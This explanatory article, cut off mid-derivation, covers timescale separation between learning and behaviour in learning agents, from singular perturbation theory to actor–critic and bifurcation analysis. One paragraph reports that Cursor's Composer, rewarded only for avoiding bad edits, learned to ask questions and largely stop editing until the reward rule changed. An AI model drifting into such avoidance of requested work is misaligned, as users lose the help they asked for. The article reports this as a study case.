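# Timescale separation between learning and acting in models of learning agents

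## What a slow–fast model of a learning agent says

A learning agent acts and, through experience, changes how it acts. It produces behaviour from moment to moment while a training rule adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine that behaviour. Slow–fast models assume that behaviour changes much more quickly than the parameters do. An analyst can then study behaviour as if the parameters were fixed, and study learning as if behaviour had already settled. The assumption makes hard problems tractable, and neural network researchers have relied on it since at least 1961. But it can fail, and then an analysis of behaviour or learning alone may be wrong about the agent as a whole.

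### The two equations

In its simplest form the model has two lines:

dx/dt = f(x, θ)

dθ/dt = ε g(x, θ)

The fast variable x covers the agent's internal activity, its actions, and the state of its environment. The slow variable θ covers the learned parameters, such as the connection strengths ("weights") of a neural network. The function f gives the direction and speed of change in x, and g gives the direction in which learning changes θ. The timescale ratio ε scales down the rate of learning. If f and g are of similar size, ε = 0.001 means that θ takes about a thousand times as long as x to move a comparable distance. "Separation" between the two timescales means that ε is much smaller than 1.

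Both x and θ are usually long lists of numbers, and their contents depend on the agent.

| Agent | x | What f describes | θ | What g describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network in training | Activity of its units on the current example | How activity spreads through the network | Weights | The correction that the training algorithm computes from the errors |
| Robot | Joint positions, speeds, motor commands, the objects it handles | Its mechanics and the control law that turns sensor readings into commands | Controller gains, which set how strongly it reacts to an error | The rule that adjusts the gains when a movement misses its target |
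| Chatbot | The conversation so far, activity inside the network, the user's replies | How the next words and the next reply follow from these | Weights | Retraining on users' reactions, where any takes place |

Each function contains both variables. Since θ appears in f, learning alters behaviour; since x appears in g, behaviour supplies the material for learning. When the current parameters produce the data from which the next parameters are learned, the arrangement is a closed loop. (A network that trains on a fixed set of photographs is not in one, because its weights have no influence on which photographs come next.)

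The software company Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions. In the company's own account, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that the reward rule penalised bad edits but did not penalise the model for writing no code. Composer came to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and its rate of editing fell steeply until staff changed the rule. Predicting that fall would take both equations, because it depended on the reward rule in g and on the behaviour that the rule was acting on.

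### Frozen systems, attractors and bifurcations

For example, a man walks into his office building every morning and takes either the stairs or the lift. The fast variable x is his position and direction in the lobby, which settles within about ten seconds. The slow variable θ is his habits, which shift over months.

The frozen system is the agent and its environment with the parameters held fixed. Here it is the man and the lobby, with his habits as they are today. This system has two attractors, the stair door and the lift door. An attractor is a state or set of states to which a system returns after small disturbances. For example, if a colleague stops the man to talk on his way to the stairs, he carries on to the stairs afterwards. Each attractor has a basin, the set of starting points that lead to it. The man ends up at the stairs when he comes in from the street and at the lift when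 he comes in from the car park.

Over the following months, each ride strengthens the lift habit a little and shrinks the basin of the stairs, until one week the basin vanishes and he takes the lift whichever way he came in. This is a bifurcation, a change in the number, kind or stability of a system's long-run states as some quantity varies. Bifurcations come in several kinds, and they can occur in learning as well as in behaviour.

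The ratio of ten seconds to three months, or about eight million seconds, gives an ε of roughly one in a million. The model can safely treat his habits as constant during one walk across the lobby. But his behavior can still change abruptly even when ε is this small. In the week when the stairs lost their basin of attraction, his habits changed no more than they had the week before, yet what he did each morning changed completely.

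### Relative speed and clock time

ε compares the speed of learning with the speed of behaviour and has no units of time, so the interval between updates, whether an hour or a second, does not by itself determine whether learning is slow. A rough estimate of ε is how far one update moves settled behaviour, multiplied by the number of updates that arrive while behaviour is settling.

Some invented figures illustrate this. Suppose that a large trading network receives one update an hour, that each update alters 30% of its decisions, and that the market around it needs ten hours to adjust. Then ε is about 0.3 × 10 = 3, and learning outruns the behaviour it is supposed to learn from. A second network receives an update every second, each altering one decision in a million, and its task settles in five seconds. Its ε is about 0.000005. (The estimate assumes that successive changes add up; if they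 partly cancel, it is too high.)

The brain is a real example of frequent but slow updating. *Stochastic Models of Neural Plasticity* (2021) deals with long-term plasticity, the lasting change in synapses, the connections between neurons. This plasticity can depend on the exact timing of individual spikes, which are fast, but it changes the strength of a connection only slowly and after a delay. Computational models reproduce this by making each update small.

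Cursor also makes Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports that it takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step. That is very quick for the industry, but Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, so it serves about 25 to 33 million requests on average between versions. This learning is slow compared with a single suggestion, which the programmer takes or ignores on the spot. It may not be slow compared with the habits programmers form around the tool, which are also part of x.

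Game-playing agents can change their preferred actions much faster than practitioners expect. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) examined agents of the DQN family (deep Q-networks), which estimate the value of every available action and mostly take the one with the highest estimate. On Atari video games, a single update changed the top-rated action in about 10% of all states, and one of the agents updated every 16 frames of play. The researchers had asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates a change of that size would take, and the median answer was 1,000.

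So experts in the field were wrong about the speed of learning by a factor of a thousand, which is a good reason not to assume separation on intuition. The figure should be read with caution, though, because any value of ε depends on which aspect of behaviour one measures. In the game Pong, the top-rated action kept changing in about 5% of states per update after the agent's performance had stopped changing, so counting switched actions makes learning look faster than recording scores does.

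Behaviour may also run at several speeds. O'Donnell (2023), in *Nonlinear slow-timescale mechanisms in synaptic plasticity*, puts the electrical dynamics of neurons at 1 to 100 milliseconds and the behaviour of a learning animal at seconds to minutes. A synaptic change that takes ten seconds is slow compared with the electrical dynamics but not with the behaviour. The frozen system settles only when every part of x that matters to learning has settled, so learning must be slow compared with the slowest of those parts.

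A toy model, again only an illustration, shows the effect of a large ε. Let dx/dt = θ − x and dθ/dt = ε(1 − x). Behaviour x moves towards θ, and learning raises θ while x is below a goal of 1. If θ is frozen, x settles at θ. Substituting x = θ into the second equation gives an equation for learning alone, dθ/dt = ε(1 − θ), in which θ rises smoothly to 1 without overshooting.

The full pair of equations approaches the goal without oscillating only while ε is at most 1/4. Its solutions are built from terms e^(λt) with λ² + λ + ε = 0, and above 1/4 the roots λ are complex, so the solutions oscillate. At ε = 1, starting from x = θ = 0, behaviour overshoots the goal by about 16%. This happens because learning keeps making adjustments before behaviour shows the effect of earlier ones, much as people scald themselves by turning up a shower before the hot water has arrived. Neither the frozen system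 nor the equation for learning alone produces this overshoot.

When ε is small, x trails θ in this example by about ε(1 − θ), so halving ε halves the gap. Wernecke, Sándor and Gros (2016), in *Attractor metadynamics in terms of target points in slow–fast systems*, introduced a general way to measure this kind of gap. At any given moment, they compute the system's target point, the state x would reach if θ stopped changing then, and record how far x is from it. In a simulated network of three neurons, they found one regime in which the average distance scales with ε, so behaviour follows the frozen system, and another in which the distance hardly depends on ε. Their slow variable is each neuron's firing threshold, not a connection weight, but the equations have the same form.

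### Learning that stops before use, and learning that does not

Engineers usually train the weights of an artificial neural network and then fix them, as Clark and Abbott (2023) observe in *Theory of Coupled Neuronal-Synaptic Dynamics*. This train-then-freeze approach removes the question once the model is in service, because ε is then exactly zero, θ is constant, and the frozen system is the whole system. According to Jain, most providers of large language models train on static data or on the work of paid labellers, and give users a new model only every few months. The model then learns only between releases, not during a conversation.

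However, freezing a network's connections can change its behavior. Clark and Abbott studied a model network in which connections strengthen between neurons that are active together. In the case they map most fully, the synapses take 2.5 times as long to change as the neurons do, so ε is 0.4. When this plasticity is strong enough, activity varies chaotically for as long as the synapses keep changing. If the synapses are halted, activity settles close to its state at that moment. Someone who examined only the frozen network would therefore find a stable state that the live network never stays in. This result comes from a mathematical model of neurons and applies to deployed AI models only to the extent that their weights also change quickly during use.

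In three settings, learning does continue during action. In online reinforcement learning, an agent keeps acting while it updates its parameters from the rewards its actions earn. Continual learning means training on a stream of data or tasks that changes over time, with no final stage after which the parameters stay fixed. Test-time adaptation updates a deployed model on the unlabelled inputs it receives in use. In all three, ε is greater than zero in use, but the definitions don't specify whether it is small.

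### Where the idea came from

The mathematics belongs to singular perturbation theory, a name Kurt Friedrichs and Wolfgang Wasow coined in the 1940s for problems with a small quantity that cannot simply be set to zero. Setting ε = 0 in the two equations as they stand stops learning altogether. If time is instead measured on the scale of learning, with τ = εt, the equations become ε dx/dτ = f(x, θ) and dθ/dτ = g(x, θ). Setting ε = 0 now reduces the first equation to f(x, θ) = 0, which means that behaviour is at rest, so the model no longer describes how behaviour settles. Andrey Tikhonov's theorem of 1952 gives conditions under which this second limit is still a good approximation, and the method of averaging extends the idea to behaviour that never comes to rest.

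In neural networks the separation goes back at least to the physicist Eduardo Caianiello, whose *Outline of a Theory of Thought-Processes and Thinking Machines* (1961) split a model brain into "neuronic equations" for its activity at each instant and "mnemonic equations" for the growth of its memory. He called the assumption behind this split the adiabatic learning hypothesis and compared it with the Born–Oppenheimer approximation, in which physicists first calculate the motion of a molecule's light, fast electrons as if its heavy nuclei stood still. He could solve the neuronic equations, despite their non-linearity, by holding their coefficients fixed.

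Caianiello's evidence that brains work this way was that electroshock or concussion erases what a person learnt in the preceding minutes or more but spares older memories. This shows that lasting storage takes time, but not that synapses stay unchanged in the meantime. He himself called the division "an artificial simplification of the actual situation".

Modellers seem to have separated activity from learning at least as much for convenience as for physiological reasons. Grossberg (2013), in a history that includes his own work, reports in *Recurrent neural networks* that Caianiello and Frank Rosenblatt, the inventor of the perceptron (an early trainable network), both uncoupled the two to simplify the analysis. Grossberg's own equations of the 1960s kept them coupled. In one of them, a weight moves towards the current activity of the cell it leads to, at a rate that depends on the activity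 of the cell it comes from, so the law for θ includes x. *Singular Perturbation Analysis of Competitive Neural Networks with Different Time Scales* (Meyer-Bäse, Ohl and Scheich, 1996) later applied formal slow–fast analysis to such networks, treating activity as the fast part and synaptic change as the slow part, and studied the stability of the two in combination.

Researchers still routinely assume this separation. The review *Adaptive Dynamical Networks* (2023) describes it as common in neuroscience and machine learning, because signals cross a network much faster than its weights change, but adds that the order could be reversed in other applications. *Plasticity-induced multistability on fast and slow timescales enables optimal information encoding* (2025) relies on the assumption when plasticity is slow, where neural activity reaches a steady state for every fixed value of the plasticity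 variable.

Researchers now take the separation of timescales less for granted. Hara and Kabashima (2026), in *DMFT analysis of Hopfield network with plasticity*, call it "an extremely powerful theoretical approximation" but no longer a self-evident premise. They cite synapses whose strength varies over milliseconds to hundreds of milliseconds, and cells in the hippocampus (a brain region involved in memory) that come to respond to a particular place within one or a few trials. In their model, a network recalls a stored pattern from an imperfect cue while its connections keep changing. Moderate plasticity lets the network recover the correct memory from a wider range of cues, but too much makes it store the faulty cue instead.

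## How fast behaviour is averaged out to leave an equation for learning alone

When learning is slow, an analyst can remove behaviour from the model and keep an equation for the parameters alone. To do this, hold θ fixed, let behaviour settle, and solve f(x, θ) = 0 for x. Call the solution h(θ). It is the behaviour that the agent settles into at those parameters. Then put h(θ) in place of x in the learning equation:

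dθ/dt = ε g(h(θ), θ)

Averaging out the fast behaviour leaves a reduced equation for learning alone. Suppose a robot arm takes a second to settle after each movement and its gains take a day to change noticeably. A simulation of the full model has to follow 86,400 movements, whereas the reduced equation gives the gains as one smooth curve over the day.

The pairs (h(θ), θ) lie on the critical manifold, the set of pairs (x, θ) at which the frozen system is at rest. If x and θ are single numbers, this is a curve in the plane, and the reduced equation describes a point moving along it. The full system generally stays slightly off the curve while learning continues, because the settled state moves whenever θ does. The reduction is therefore an approximation, and its usefulness depends on how large the error is and how long it stays small.

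### Tikhonov's conditions

Galtier, Faugeras and Bressloff (2018) state Tikhonov's theorem in *Hebbian learning of recurrent connections*. The theorem assumes that the full and reduced equations have unique solutions, that h(θ) is an isolated root of f(x, θ) = 0 and is stable uniformly in θ, and that the starting behaviour lies in the basin of attraction of h(θ). Under these conditions, as ε goes to zero, θ approaches the solution of the reduced learning equation over a finite stretch of learning time, and behaviour approaches h(θ) except during a short period at the start.

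A root is isolated if no other rest state lies arbitrarily close to it at the same θ. Suppose two motors share a load θ and the control law corrects only their total force. Every division of the load between them is then a rest state, so there is no single h(θ) to substitute. If learning depends on how hard one of the motors works, it also depends on how they divided the load at the start, and an equation in θ alone does not include that information.

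To see why stability matters, suppose behaviour x follows dx/dt = −a(x − θ), where a is the rate at which x returns to its settled value θ, and learning raises θ at a constant speed ε. Behaviour then trails θ by ε/a. With ε = 0.001 and a = 1, the gap is only 0.001. If a fell to 0.001 at some value of θ and stayed there, the gap would grow towards 1, even though learning had not sped up. "Uniformly stable" means that a stays above some fixed positive number for every θ that learning visits. This condition fails near a fold, where behaviour settles ever more slowly. If a is negative, behaviour moves away from the rest state, and the reduced equation does not describe what the agent does.

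When the fast behaviour has more than one stable rest state, the equation for learning depends on which basin of attraction the agent starts in. Let dx/dt = x − x³, which has stable rest states at −1 and 1 and an unstable one at 0, and let dθ/dt = εx. An agent that starts at x = 0.1 settles at 1 and its θ rises, while one that starts at x = −0.1 settles at −1 and its θ falls. Each stable rest state has its own reduced learning equation, and using the wrong one here reverses the predicted direction of learning.

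### The size of the error and the initial transient

Berglund (2001), in *Perturbation Theory of Dynamical Systems*, proves a version of the theorem with explicit errors. He assumes that small disturbances to settled behaviour die away at a rate of at least a₀, whatever the value of θ, and that f, g and their first two derivatives are bounded. Behaviour must also start close enough to h(θ). Measured in learning time, τ = εt, the gap then obeys

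|x(τ) − h(θ(τ))| ≤ c₁ε + c₂ |x(0) − h(θ(0))| e^(−Kτ/ε)

where c₁, c₂ and K do not depend on ε. The exponential term is the initial transient, in which behaviour closes whatever gap it started with. The term c₁ε remains for as long as learning continues.

The proof bounds the gap between behaviour x and its settled state h(θ). The frozen system pulls x towards h(θ), while learning keeps moving h(θ) away. If x is a single number and h(θ) moves at a speed of at most W in learning time, Berglund obtains c₁ = 2W/a₀, where a₀ is the rate at which x returns to h(θ). The lasting error is therefore at most about 2Wε/a₀.

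The transient takes a learning time of order ε|log ε|. This is about |log ε| settling times of the behaviour, or roughly seven when ε = 0.001. The frozen system is a good approximation during the transient, because θ has barely moved, and the reduced equation is a good approximation afterwards. One of Berglund's examples, ε dx/dτ = −x + sin θ with dθ/dτ = 1, has an exact solution that shows both phases. After the transient, x equals (sin θ − ε cos θ)/(1 + ε²), which is always within ε of the settled value sin θ.

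The error in θ is also of order ε, but Berglund's bound on it includes a factor e^(K₁τ), where K₁ measures how strongly the reduced equation responds to a change in θ. If K₁ and the other constant are both 1 and ε is 0.001, the bound reaches 1 at τ ≈ 7 and is of little use after that, though the true error may still be tiny. When the reduced equation leads to a stable equilibrium, neighbouring solutions converge and errors shrink. Otherwise, a long training run can continue past the point where the bound is useful.

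### What Fenichel's theorem adds

Tikhonov's theorem compares two solutions for a limited time, whereas Neil Fenichel's theorem gives an exact equation for learning. As stated in *Geometric singular perturbation theory for stochastic differential equations* (Berglund and Gentz, 2002), Fenichel's theorem applies when disturbances to the rest states grow or decay at rates bounded away from zero. For small enough ε, the full system then has an invariant manifold, a surface x = h(θ) + O(ε), where O(ε) is a correction of order ε. A system that starts on this surface stays on it while θ remains in the region considered. Behaviour on the surface is a function of θ, so the equation for θ alone is exact there.

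If the critical manifold is uniformly attracting, solutions that start nearby converge exponentially fast to solutions on the surface. As ε goes to zero, motion on the surface converges to motion under the reduced equation, which *Computational singular perturbation method for nonstandard slow-fast systems* (2019) states as part of the theorem.

In the toy learner of the previous section (dx/dt = θ − x and dθ/dt = ε(1 − x)), the surface is a straight line, x = 1 − m(1 − θ), with m = (1 − √(1 − 4ε))/(2ε). The exact learning equation on this line is dθ/dt = εm(1 − θ), and the reduced equation is the same without the factor m. At ε = 0.1, m is about 1.13, so learning runs 13% faster than the reduced equation predicts, because the lag keeps behaviour further from its goal and makes the corrections larger. At ε = 1/4, m reaches 2. Above that value the square root is not real, so the line no longer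 exists and the learner oscillates. For most systems the corresponding threshold is unknown, because the theorem guarantees only that a positive one exists.

The series h(θ) + εu₁(θ) + ε²u₂(θ) + … approximates the surface, but Berglund warns that such a series usually diverges. In his example, stopping after about 1/ε terms gives the smallest error, which is of order e^(−1/ε).

### Behaviour that never comes to rest

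A walking robot or a game-playing agent never reaches a rest state, so solving f(x, θ) = 0 is no help. The method of averaging uses the long-run distribution of behaviour instead. Let π_θ be the distribution of x when θ is fixed, that is, the share of time the agent spends in each state. The reduced learning equation becomes

dθ/dt = ε ∫ g(x, θ) π_θ(dx)

The right-hand side is the average learning update, with each state weighted by how often it occurs. The argument relies on a window of time long enough for x to pass through its typical states in their typical proportions, but short enough that θ hardly changes. The total update over the window is then close to the average update multiplied by the window's length. For periodic behaviour, the resulting error in θ is of order ε over times of order 1/ε.

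The updates themselves have to be averaged, not just the behaviour. If a joint swings sinusoidally between −1 and 1 and the update is proportional to x², the average position is 0 but the average of x² is 1/2. Inserting the average position into g would therefore give an update of 0, wrongly implying that nothing was being learned.

For random behaviour, the mixing time takes the place of the settling time. It is the time a random process needs to get close to its long-run distribution regardless of its starting state. Suppose a game has two levels, and an agent changes level about once every 10,000 moves but can relearn its habits in 500. Its behaviour mixes quickly within each level, but mixing across both levels takes longer than learning. The agent therefore adapts to each level in turn, whereas the averaged equation predicts a steady compromise between the two.

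### An earlier case: Hebbian learning

Galtier and colleagues applied both methods to a network whose connections change by Hebb's rule, which strengthens the connection between two neurons in proportion to the product of their activities. Their equations are

dx/dt = −x + θS(x) + I

dθ/dt = ε(S(x)S(x)ᵀ − μθ)

Here x is the activity of the neurons, θ the matrix of connection strengths, and I the current input. S converts activity into firing rates, and μ sets how quickly connections decay. The network cycles through M inputs in a period T, so the model has three timescales to separate. Activity must settle while one input is showing, and a whole cycle must be short compared with the time learning takes.

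Tikhonov's theorem removes the activity by giving each input a its settled state x_a. Averaging then removes the cycle and leaves

dθ/dt = ε( (1/M) Σ S(x_a)S(x_a)ᵀ − μθ )

with the sum taken over the M inputs. The condition that makes this work is weak coupling: the steepest slope of S multiplied by the size of θ must be less than 1. Each input then has only one settled state, and every starting point is in its basin. Strong enough decay μ ensures this, because it limits how large the connections can become. The price is that the analysis excludes networks with several stable states for the same input, which is how a Hopfield network (the type used here) normally stores several memories.

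The averaged system has an energy function that decreases throughout learning, so it always converges to an equilibrium. The final connections reflect the correlations among the inputs.

To check the approximation, they simulated ten neurons with ten random inputs and compared the final connections in the exact and averaged systems at several values of ε and T/M. The run they show over time uses T = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, so εT = 1. A cycle is then as long as the timescale of learning, which puts this run outside the conditions of their derivation.

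### Discrete steps with noise

Learning algorithms move in separate steps and work from noisy samples. Two-timescale stochastic approximation is the version of the theory for them, and Borkar (2024) sets it out in *Stochastic Approximation with Two Time Scales*:

x(n+1) = x(n) + a(n)[f(x(n), θ(n)) + noise]

θ(n+1) = θ(n) + b(n)[g(x(n), θ(n)) + noise]

In these algorithms the fast variable x is often itself learned, such as a running estimate of how good each action is. *Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise* (2020) explains why the two-timescale method is attractive. Many procedures need the result of an inner calculation before every outer step. The traditional method runs the inner calculation almost to the end each time, while the two-timescale method runs both at once and gives the outer one smaller steps.

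Borkar's step sizes, a(n) and b(n), must meet three conditions. Each must sum to infinity, so that neither variable stops before reaching its limit. Their squares must have finite sums, so that the noise dies out. Finally, the ratio b(n)/a(n), which is ε, must shrink to zero as training proceeds. With a(n) = n^(−0.6) and b(n) = 1/n, for example, ε is about 0.06 at step 1,000 and 0.004 at step 1,000,000. If the ratio settled at a positive constant instead, the scheme would have only one timescale, as *Finite Sample Analysis of Two-Timescale Stochastic Approximation with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out. The classical theorem therefore does not directly cover a system that trains indefinitely with two fixed step sizes.

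Suppose the frozen system has a single stable equilibrium h(θ) that is Lipschitz in θ (a change in θ moves it by at most a fixed multiple of that change). Suppose also the reduced learning equation has a single equilibrium θ* that attracts every starting point. Then, with probability one, x(n) converges to h(θ*) and θ(n) converges to θ*.

The proof also requires x(n) and θ(n) to stay bounded, which researchers usually must prove separately. *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls boundedness a critical prerequisite and says it is widely considered hard to prove. *Convergence of Two Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (2026) derives boundedness from other assumptions and also gives convergence rates.

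Proving that an algorithm converges in the limit does not show how far it strays on the way. *Concentration bounds for two time scale stochastic approximation* (Borkar and Pattathil, 2018) bounds this deviation with high probability by treating the algorithm as a noisy, step-by-step version of the slow–fast equations. For continuous noise and a fixed ε, Berglund and Gentz show that paths stay in a layer around Fenichel's surface. The chance of leaving a layer of half-width d by learning time τ is roughly (τ²/ε)e^(−d²/2σ²), where σ is the strength of the noise. With ε = 0.001, τ = 1 and d = 5σ, this is about 0.4%, ignoring constants. The estimate holds only while the system stays away from bifurcations.

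Researchers still use the two-timescale argument for new algorithms. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (Panda, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it to prove that a method that penalises variable rewards converges. Other convergence proofs for algorithms of this family do not use the timescale separation.

Borkar's 2024 paper covers the case where the frozen system has more than one long-run distribution. Each θ then has a set of possible average updates, and the theory establishes only that dθ/dt lies in that set. In the earlier example with dx/dt = x − x³ and dθ/dt = εx, the long-run distributions are all the mixtures of −1, 0 and 1, so dθ/dt could be anything from −ε to ε, and the theory does not determine whether θ rises or falls. Borkar describes finding a rule that selects the right distribution as an open problem.

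### An actor–critic model with the population included

An actor–critic agent has a policy (the actor), which chooses actions, and a value estimate (the critic), which predicts rewards and guides changes to the policy. *Global attractors and fast-slow reduction for finite-state actor-critic mean dynamics* (Prytula, 2026) models such an agent together with the users it acts on. The main example is a recommender system, whose choices change users' states and which is trained on their responses.

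The fast variable x is the distribution of users over a finite number of states. The slow variables are the policy parameters θ and the weights w of the value estimate. In learning time,

dθ/dτ = G(θ, w, x)

dw/dτ = b(θ, x) − A(θ, x)w

ε dx/dτ = Q(θ)x

G changes the policy towards higher value as estimated by the critic, the equation for w fits the value estimate to current rewards, and Q(θ) contains the rates at which users move between states under the current policy. Under a fixed policy, individual users keep moving, but their distribution across states settles. Using this distribution as the variable turns an averaging problem into one of Tikhonov's kind, where h(θ) is the long-run distribution under policy θ.

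Prytula keeps θ inside a box by slowing it down near the walls, adds a term to A that stops w from growing without limit, and requires Q to be Lipschitz in θ. These assumptions guarantee a global attractor for every positive ε, however large. A global attractor is a bounded set that draws in every trajectory. It can contain unstable equilibria and the paths that lead away from them, so the term is broader here than in the lobby example.

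The reduction needs two more assumptions. Under every fixed policy, the effect of the starting distribution must decay exponentially, at a rate that has the same positive lower limit for all policies. This effect must also decay exponentially while the policy is changing, which fast decay under each policy separately does not guarantee. Prytula gives a simple sufficient condition for this: there is a state that users can enter directly from every other state, under every policy, at no less than a fixed positive rate. A home page to which users keep returning might be such a state.

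The main theorem then bounds the distance between the full system and the reduced one at any time τ up to a chosen limit T:

distance ≤ C_T ( e^(−γτ/ε) |x(0) − h(θ(0))| + ε )

The exponential term is again the initial transient, where γ is the rate of forgetting along a changing path. The other term is the lasting lag. C_T does not depend on ε, but in the proof it contains a factor that grows exponentially with T.

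Slow mixing raises the bound on the lag in two ways, which the compact formula doesn't show. It increases the estimated sensitivity of h(θ) to the policy, and it makes the distribution slower to catch up. If both forgetting rates halve, the bound on the lag in x quadruples.

### The two-state example

Prytula illustrates the theorems with two user states and two actions. The right action earns 1 in state 1 and 1/2 in state 2, and the wrong one earns nothing. Let x be the share of users in state 1 and p = 1/(1 + e^(−2θ)) the probability of the right action. The equations are

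dθ/dτ = 2(1 − θ²)p(1 − p)(x/2 + 1/2 + w − 2θ)

dw/dτ = p(x + 1)/2 − (1 + p)w

ε dx/dτ = 1 + θ/2 − 2x

When the policy is fixed, x settles at h(θ) = 1/2 + θ/4, so a higher θ brings more users into the higher-payoff state. Substituting h(θ) for x gives a reduced system in only θ and w. At ε = 2, where the timescales are not separated, three simulated trajectories converge to the same equilibrium, (θ, w, x) ≈ (0.59, 0.36, 0.65).

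Prytula also runs the example at ε = 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, starting with x = 0.05 when its settled value is 0.55. The gap closes quickly at first, and the error in θ and w stays proportional to ε. This agrees with the theorem but is an easy test, because the equilibrium is in the same place for every ε, as Prytula notes. Linearising the equations shows that it is also stable for every positive ε, so learning without the separation would take a different path to the same equilibrium.

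Prytula describes the global attractor in this example as numerically a single point, but by the paper's own definition it is larger. The factor 1 − θ² stops θ from changing at exactly 1 and −1, so there is an equilibrium on each wall of the box. The global attractor must include both, and the paths that lead from them to the interior equilibrium. The wall equilibria are unstable, and Prytula warns elsewhere in the paper that the box can create such artefacts.

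### Whether a small ε rules out new long-run behaviour

The paper's last result is that, as ε goes to zero, every point of the full system's global attractor comes arbitrarily close to some point of the reduced system's attractor. Prytula concludes from this that, as mixing becomes faster, the full system cannot develop limit cycles, extra equilibria or other recurrent behaviour that the reduced system lacks.

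That conclusion is too strong, because closeness of the sets rules out long-run behaviour far from the reduced attractor but allows different motion near it. Berglund gives an example. The equation dθ/dt = −θ³ has one equilibrium, at 0, which attracts every solution. Adding a small term εθ, with ε > 0, makes 0 unstable and creates two new equilibria at ±√ε. These approach 0 as ε vanishes, so the sets converge, but the behaviour differs at every positive ε.

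Prytula's model cannot have extra equilibria of this sort. At any equilibrium of the full system, x must equal h(θ), which reduces the other two equations to those of the reduced system. The full and reduced systems therefore have the same equilibria at every ε, and this argument does not rely on the convergence of sets.

Limit cycles are another matter. Here is an invented system with one fast variable x and two slow ones, u and v, where r² = u² + v²:

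ε dx/dτ = u − x

du/dτ = v − ur²

dv/dτ = −x − vr²

Replacing x with its settled value u gives a reduced system that spirals into the origin from every starting point. In the full system, x lags behind u by about εv, which adds a term εv to the equation for v. Close to the origin this term is stronger than the damping from r², so the origin is unstable for every positive ε. When ε is small, nearby solutions approach a cycle of radius about √(ε/2). The radius is about 0.1 at ε = 0.02, and halving it requires an ε four times smaller. The cycle shrinks into the origin as ε goes to zero, as set convergence requires, but the reduced system has no cycle.

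This example shows that Prytula's theorem does not rule out cycling, but it does not show that his agent would cycle, because the example is not an actor–critic model. It works because the linear part of the reduced system neither damps nor amplifies oscillations near the origin, so a correction of order ε determines whether they shrink or grow. If small disturbances to the reduced system's equilibria and cycles all grow or decay exponentially, small corrections do not change their stability. Fenichel's theorem guarantees that the corrections are small as long as the transition rates vary smoothly with the policy. Berglund notes that most systems with two variables are robust in this way, which would cover a model with one policy parameter and one value weight, but that little is known about systems with more variables.

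The paper is a single-author preprint. Prytula checked its theorems in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof, which is good evidence that they follow from their assumptions. The check also uncovered a degenerate case that needed separate treatment. Lean does not verify the claim about new behaviour, which is an interpretation of a theorem, and it cannot check whether the assumptions fit real systems. Prytula writes that mixing is typically much faster than policy change in practice, but offers no measurements. Measurements would be useful because the game-playing agents switched their preferred action in a tenth of all states after one update.

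## Bifurcations in behaviour, in learning and in the coupled system

A learning agent can bifurcate in its behaviour, in its learning, or only in the combination of the two. A behavioural bifurcation changes the long-run states of the frozen system as θ varies. A learning bifurcation changes the long-run states of the reduced learning equation, usually because the task or the learning rule has changed. A coupled bifurcation changes the long-run states of the full system even though the frozen system and the reduced equation both stay stable. Slowing the learning can help only against coupled bifurcations.

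### The determinant argument

The equilibria of the coupled system are the pairs (x, θ) at which f = 0 and g = 0. Neither condition contains ε, so changing the speed of learning cannot create, remove or move an equilibrium, though it can change whether an equilibrium is stable.

That depends on what happens to small disturbances. The Jacobian matrix, which collects the derivatives of each equation with respect to each variable, gives the answer:

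J = [ f_x, f_θ ; εg_x, εg_θ ]

Here f_x is the derivative of f with respect to x, other subscripts likewise denote derivatives, and the semicolon separates the two rows. The eigenvalues of J are the rates at which disturbances grow or shrink. If all of them have negative real parts, the equilibrium is stable. If they include a complex pair, the disturbance oscillates as it grows or shrinks.

The determinant of J is the product of its eigenvalues. Where f_x is invertible, it splits into factors:

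det J = ε^m · det(f_x) · det(R), with R = g_θ − g_x f_x⁻¹ f_θ

The exponent m is the number of learned parameters. R is the Jacobian of the reduced learning equation, apart from a factor ε. This follows from differentiating g(h(θ), θ) with respect to θ, since settled behaviour h(θ) has derivative −f_x⁻¹ f_θ.

An equilibrium can appear, vanish or merge with another only where J has a zero eigenvalue, so that det J = 0. If f_x is invertible and ε is positive, this is equivalent to det R = 0. Since R does not contain ε, these events happen at the same parameter values as in the reduced equation, however fast the agent learns. Changing ε cannot move an eigenvalue through zero, so it can change an equilibrium's stability only by moving a complex pair across the imaginary axis, which is a Hopf bifurcation.

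Kuehn (2011), in *A Mathematical Framework for Critical Transitions*, points out that when one quantity varies, folds and Hopf bifurcations are the only generic bifurcations of equilibria, meaning the only ones that need no symmetry or special tuning.

The sign of det J is also the same for every ε. If the frozen system is stable and the reduced equation has exactly one direction in which disturbances grow, then J has an odd number of positive eigenvalues for every ε. It therefore has at least one, so no learning rate can stabilise that equilibrium.

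Fiez and Ratliff (2020), in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, use the same factorisation for two-player games in which one player lowers a cost while the other raises it. The second player learns τ times as fast as the first, so ε is 1/τ. The determinant cannot change sign, so they drop it from their stability test. The rest of the test gives the exact value of τ above which an equilibrium stays stable.

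As ε shrinks, one group of eigenvalues approaches those of f_x and the other approaches ε times those of R. For small enough ε, an equilibrium is therefore stable if both the frozen system and the reduced equation are stable there, and unstable if either is unstable. If either is neutral, small corrections determine stability, as in the invented system whose limit cycle the reduction failed to predict. A coupled bifurcation thus requires either an ε that is not small or a frozen system close to losing its stability.

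The following three models are illustrations and do not describe any particular AI system.

### Model A: a learner that cycles between two habits

dx/dt = x − x³ + θ

dθ/dt = ε(r − x)

Learning raises θ when behaviour x is below a target r and lowers θ when x is above r. With θ fixed, the agent's rest states lie on an S-shaped critical manifold, θ = x³ − x, with folds at (x, θ) = (0.577, −0.385) and (−0.577, 0.385). For any fixed θ between −0.385 and 0.385, the agent has two stable rest states, or habits, one with x above 0.577 and one with x below −0.577, and an unstable rest state between them.

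The coupled system has a single equilibrium, at x = r and θ = r³ − r. Its eigenvalues s satisfy

s² − (1 − 3r²)s + ε = 0

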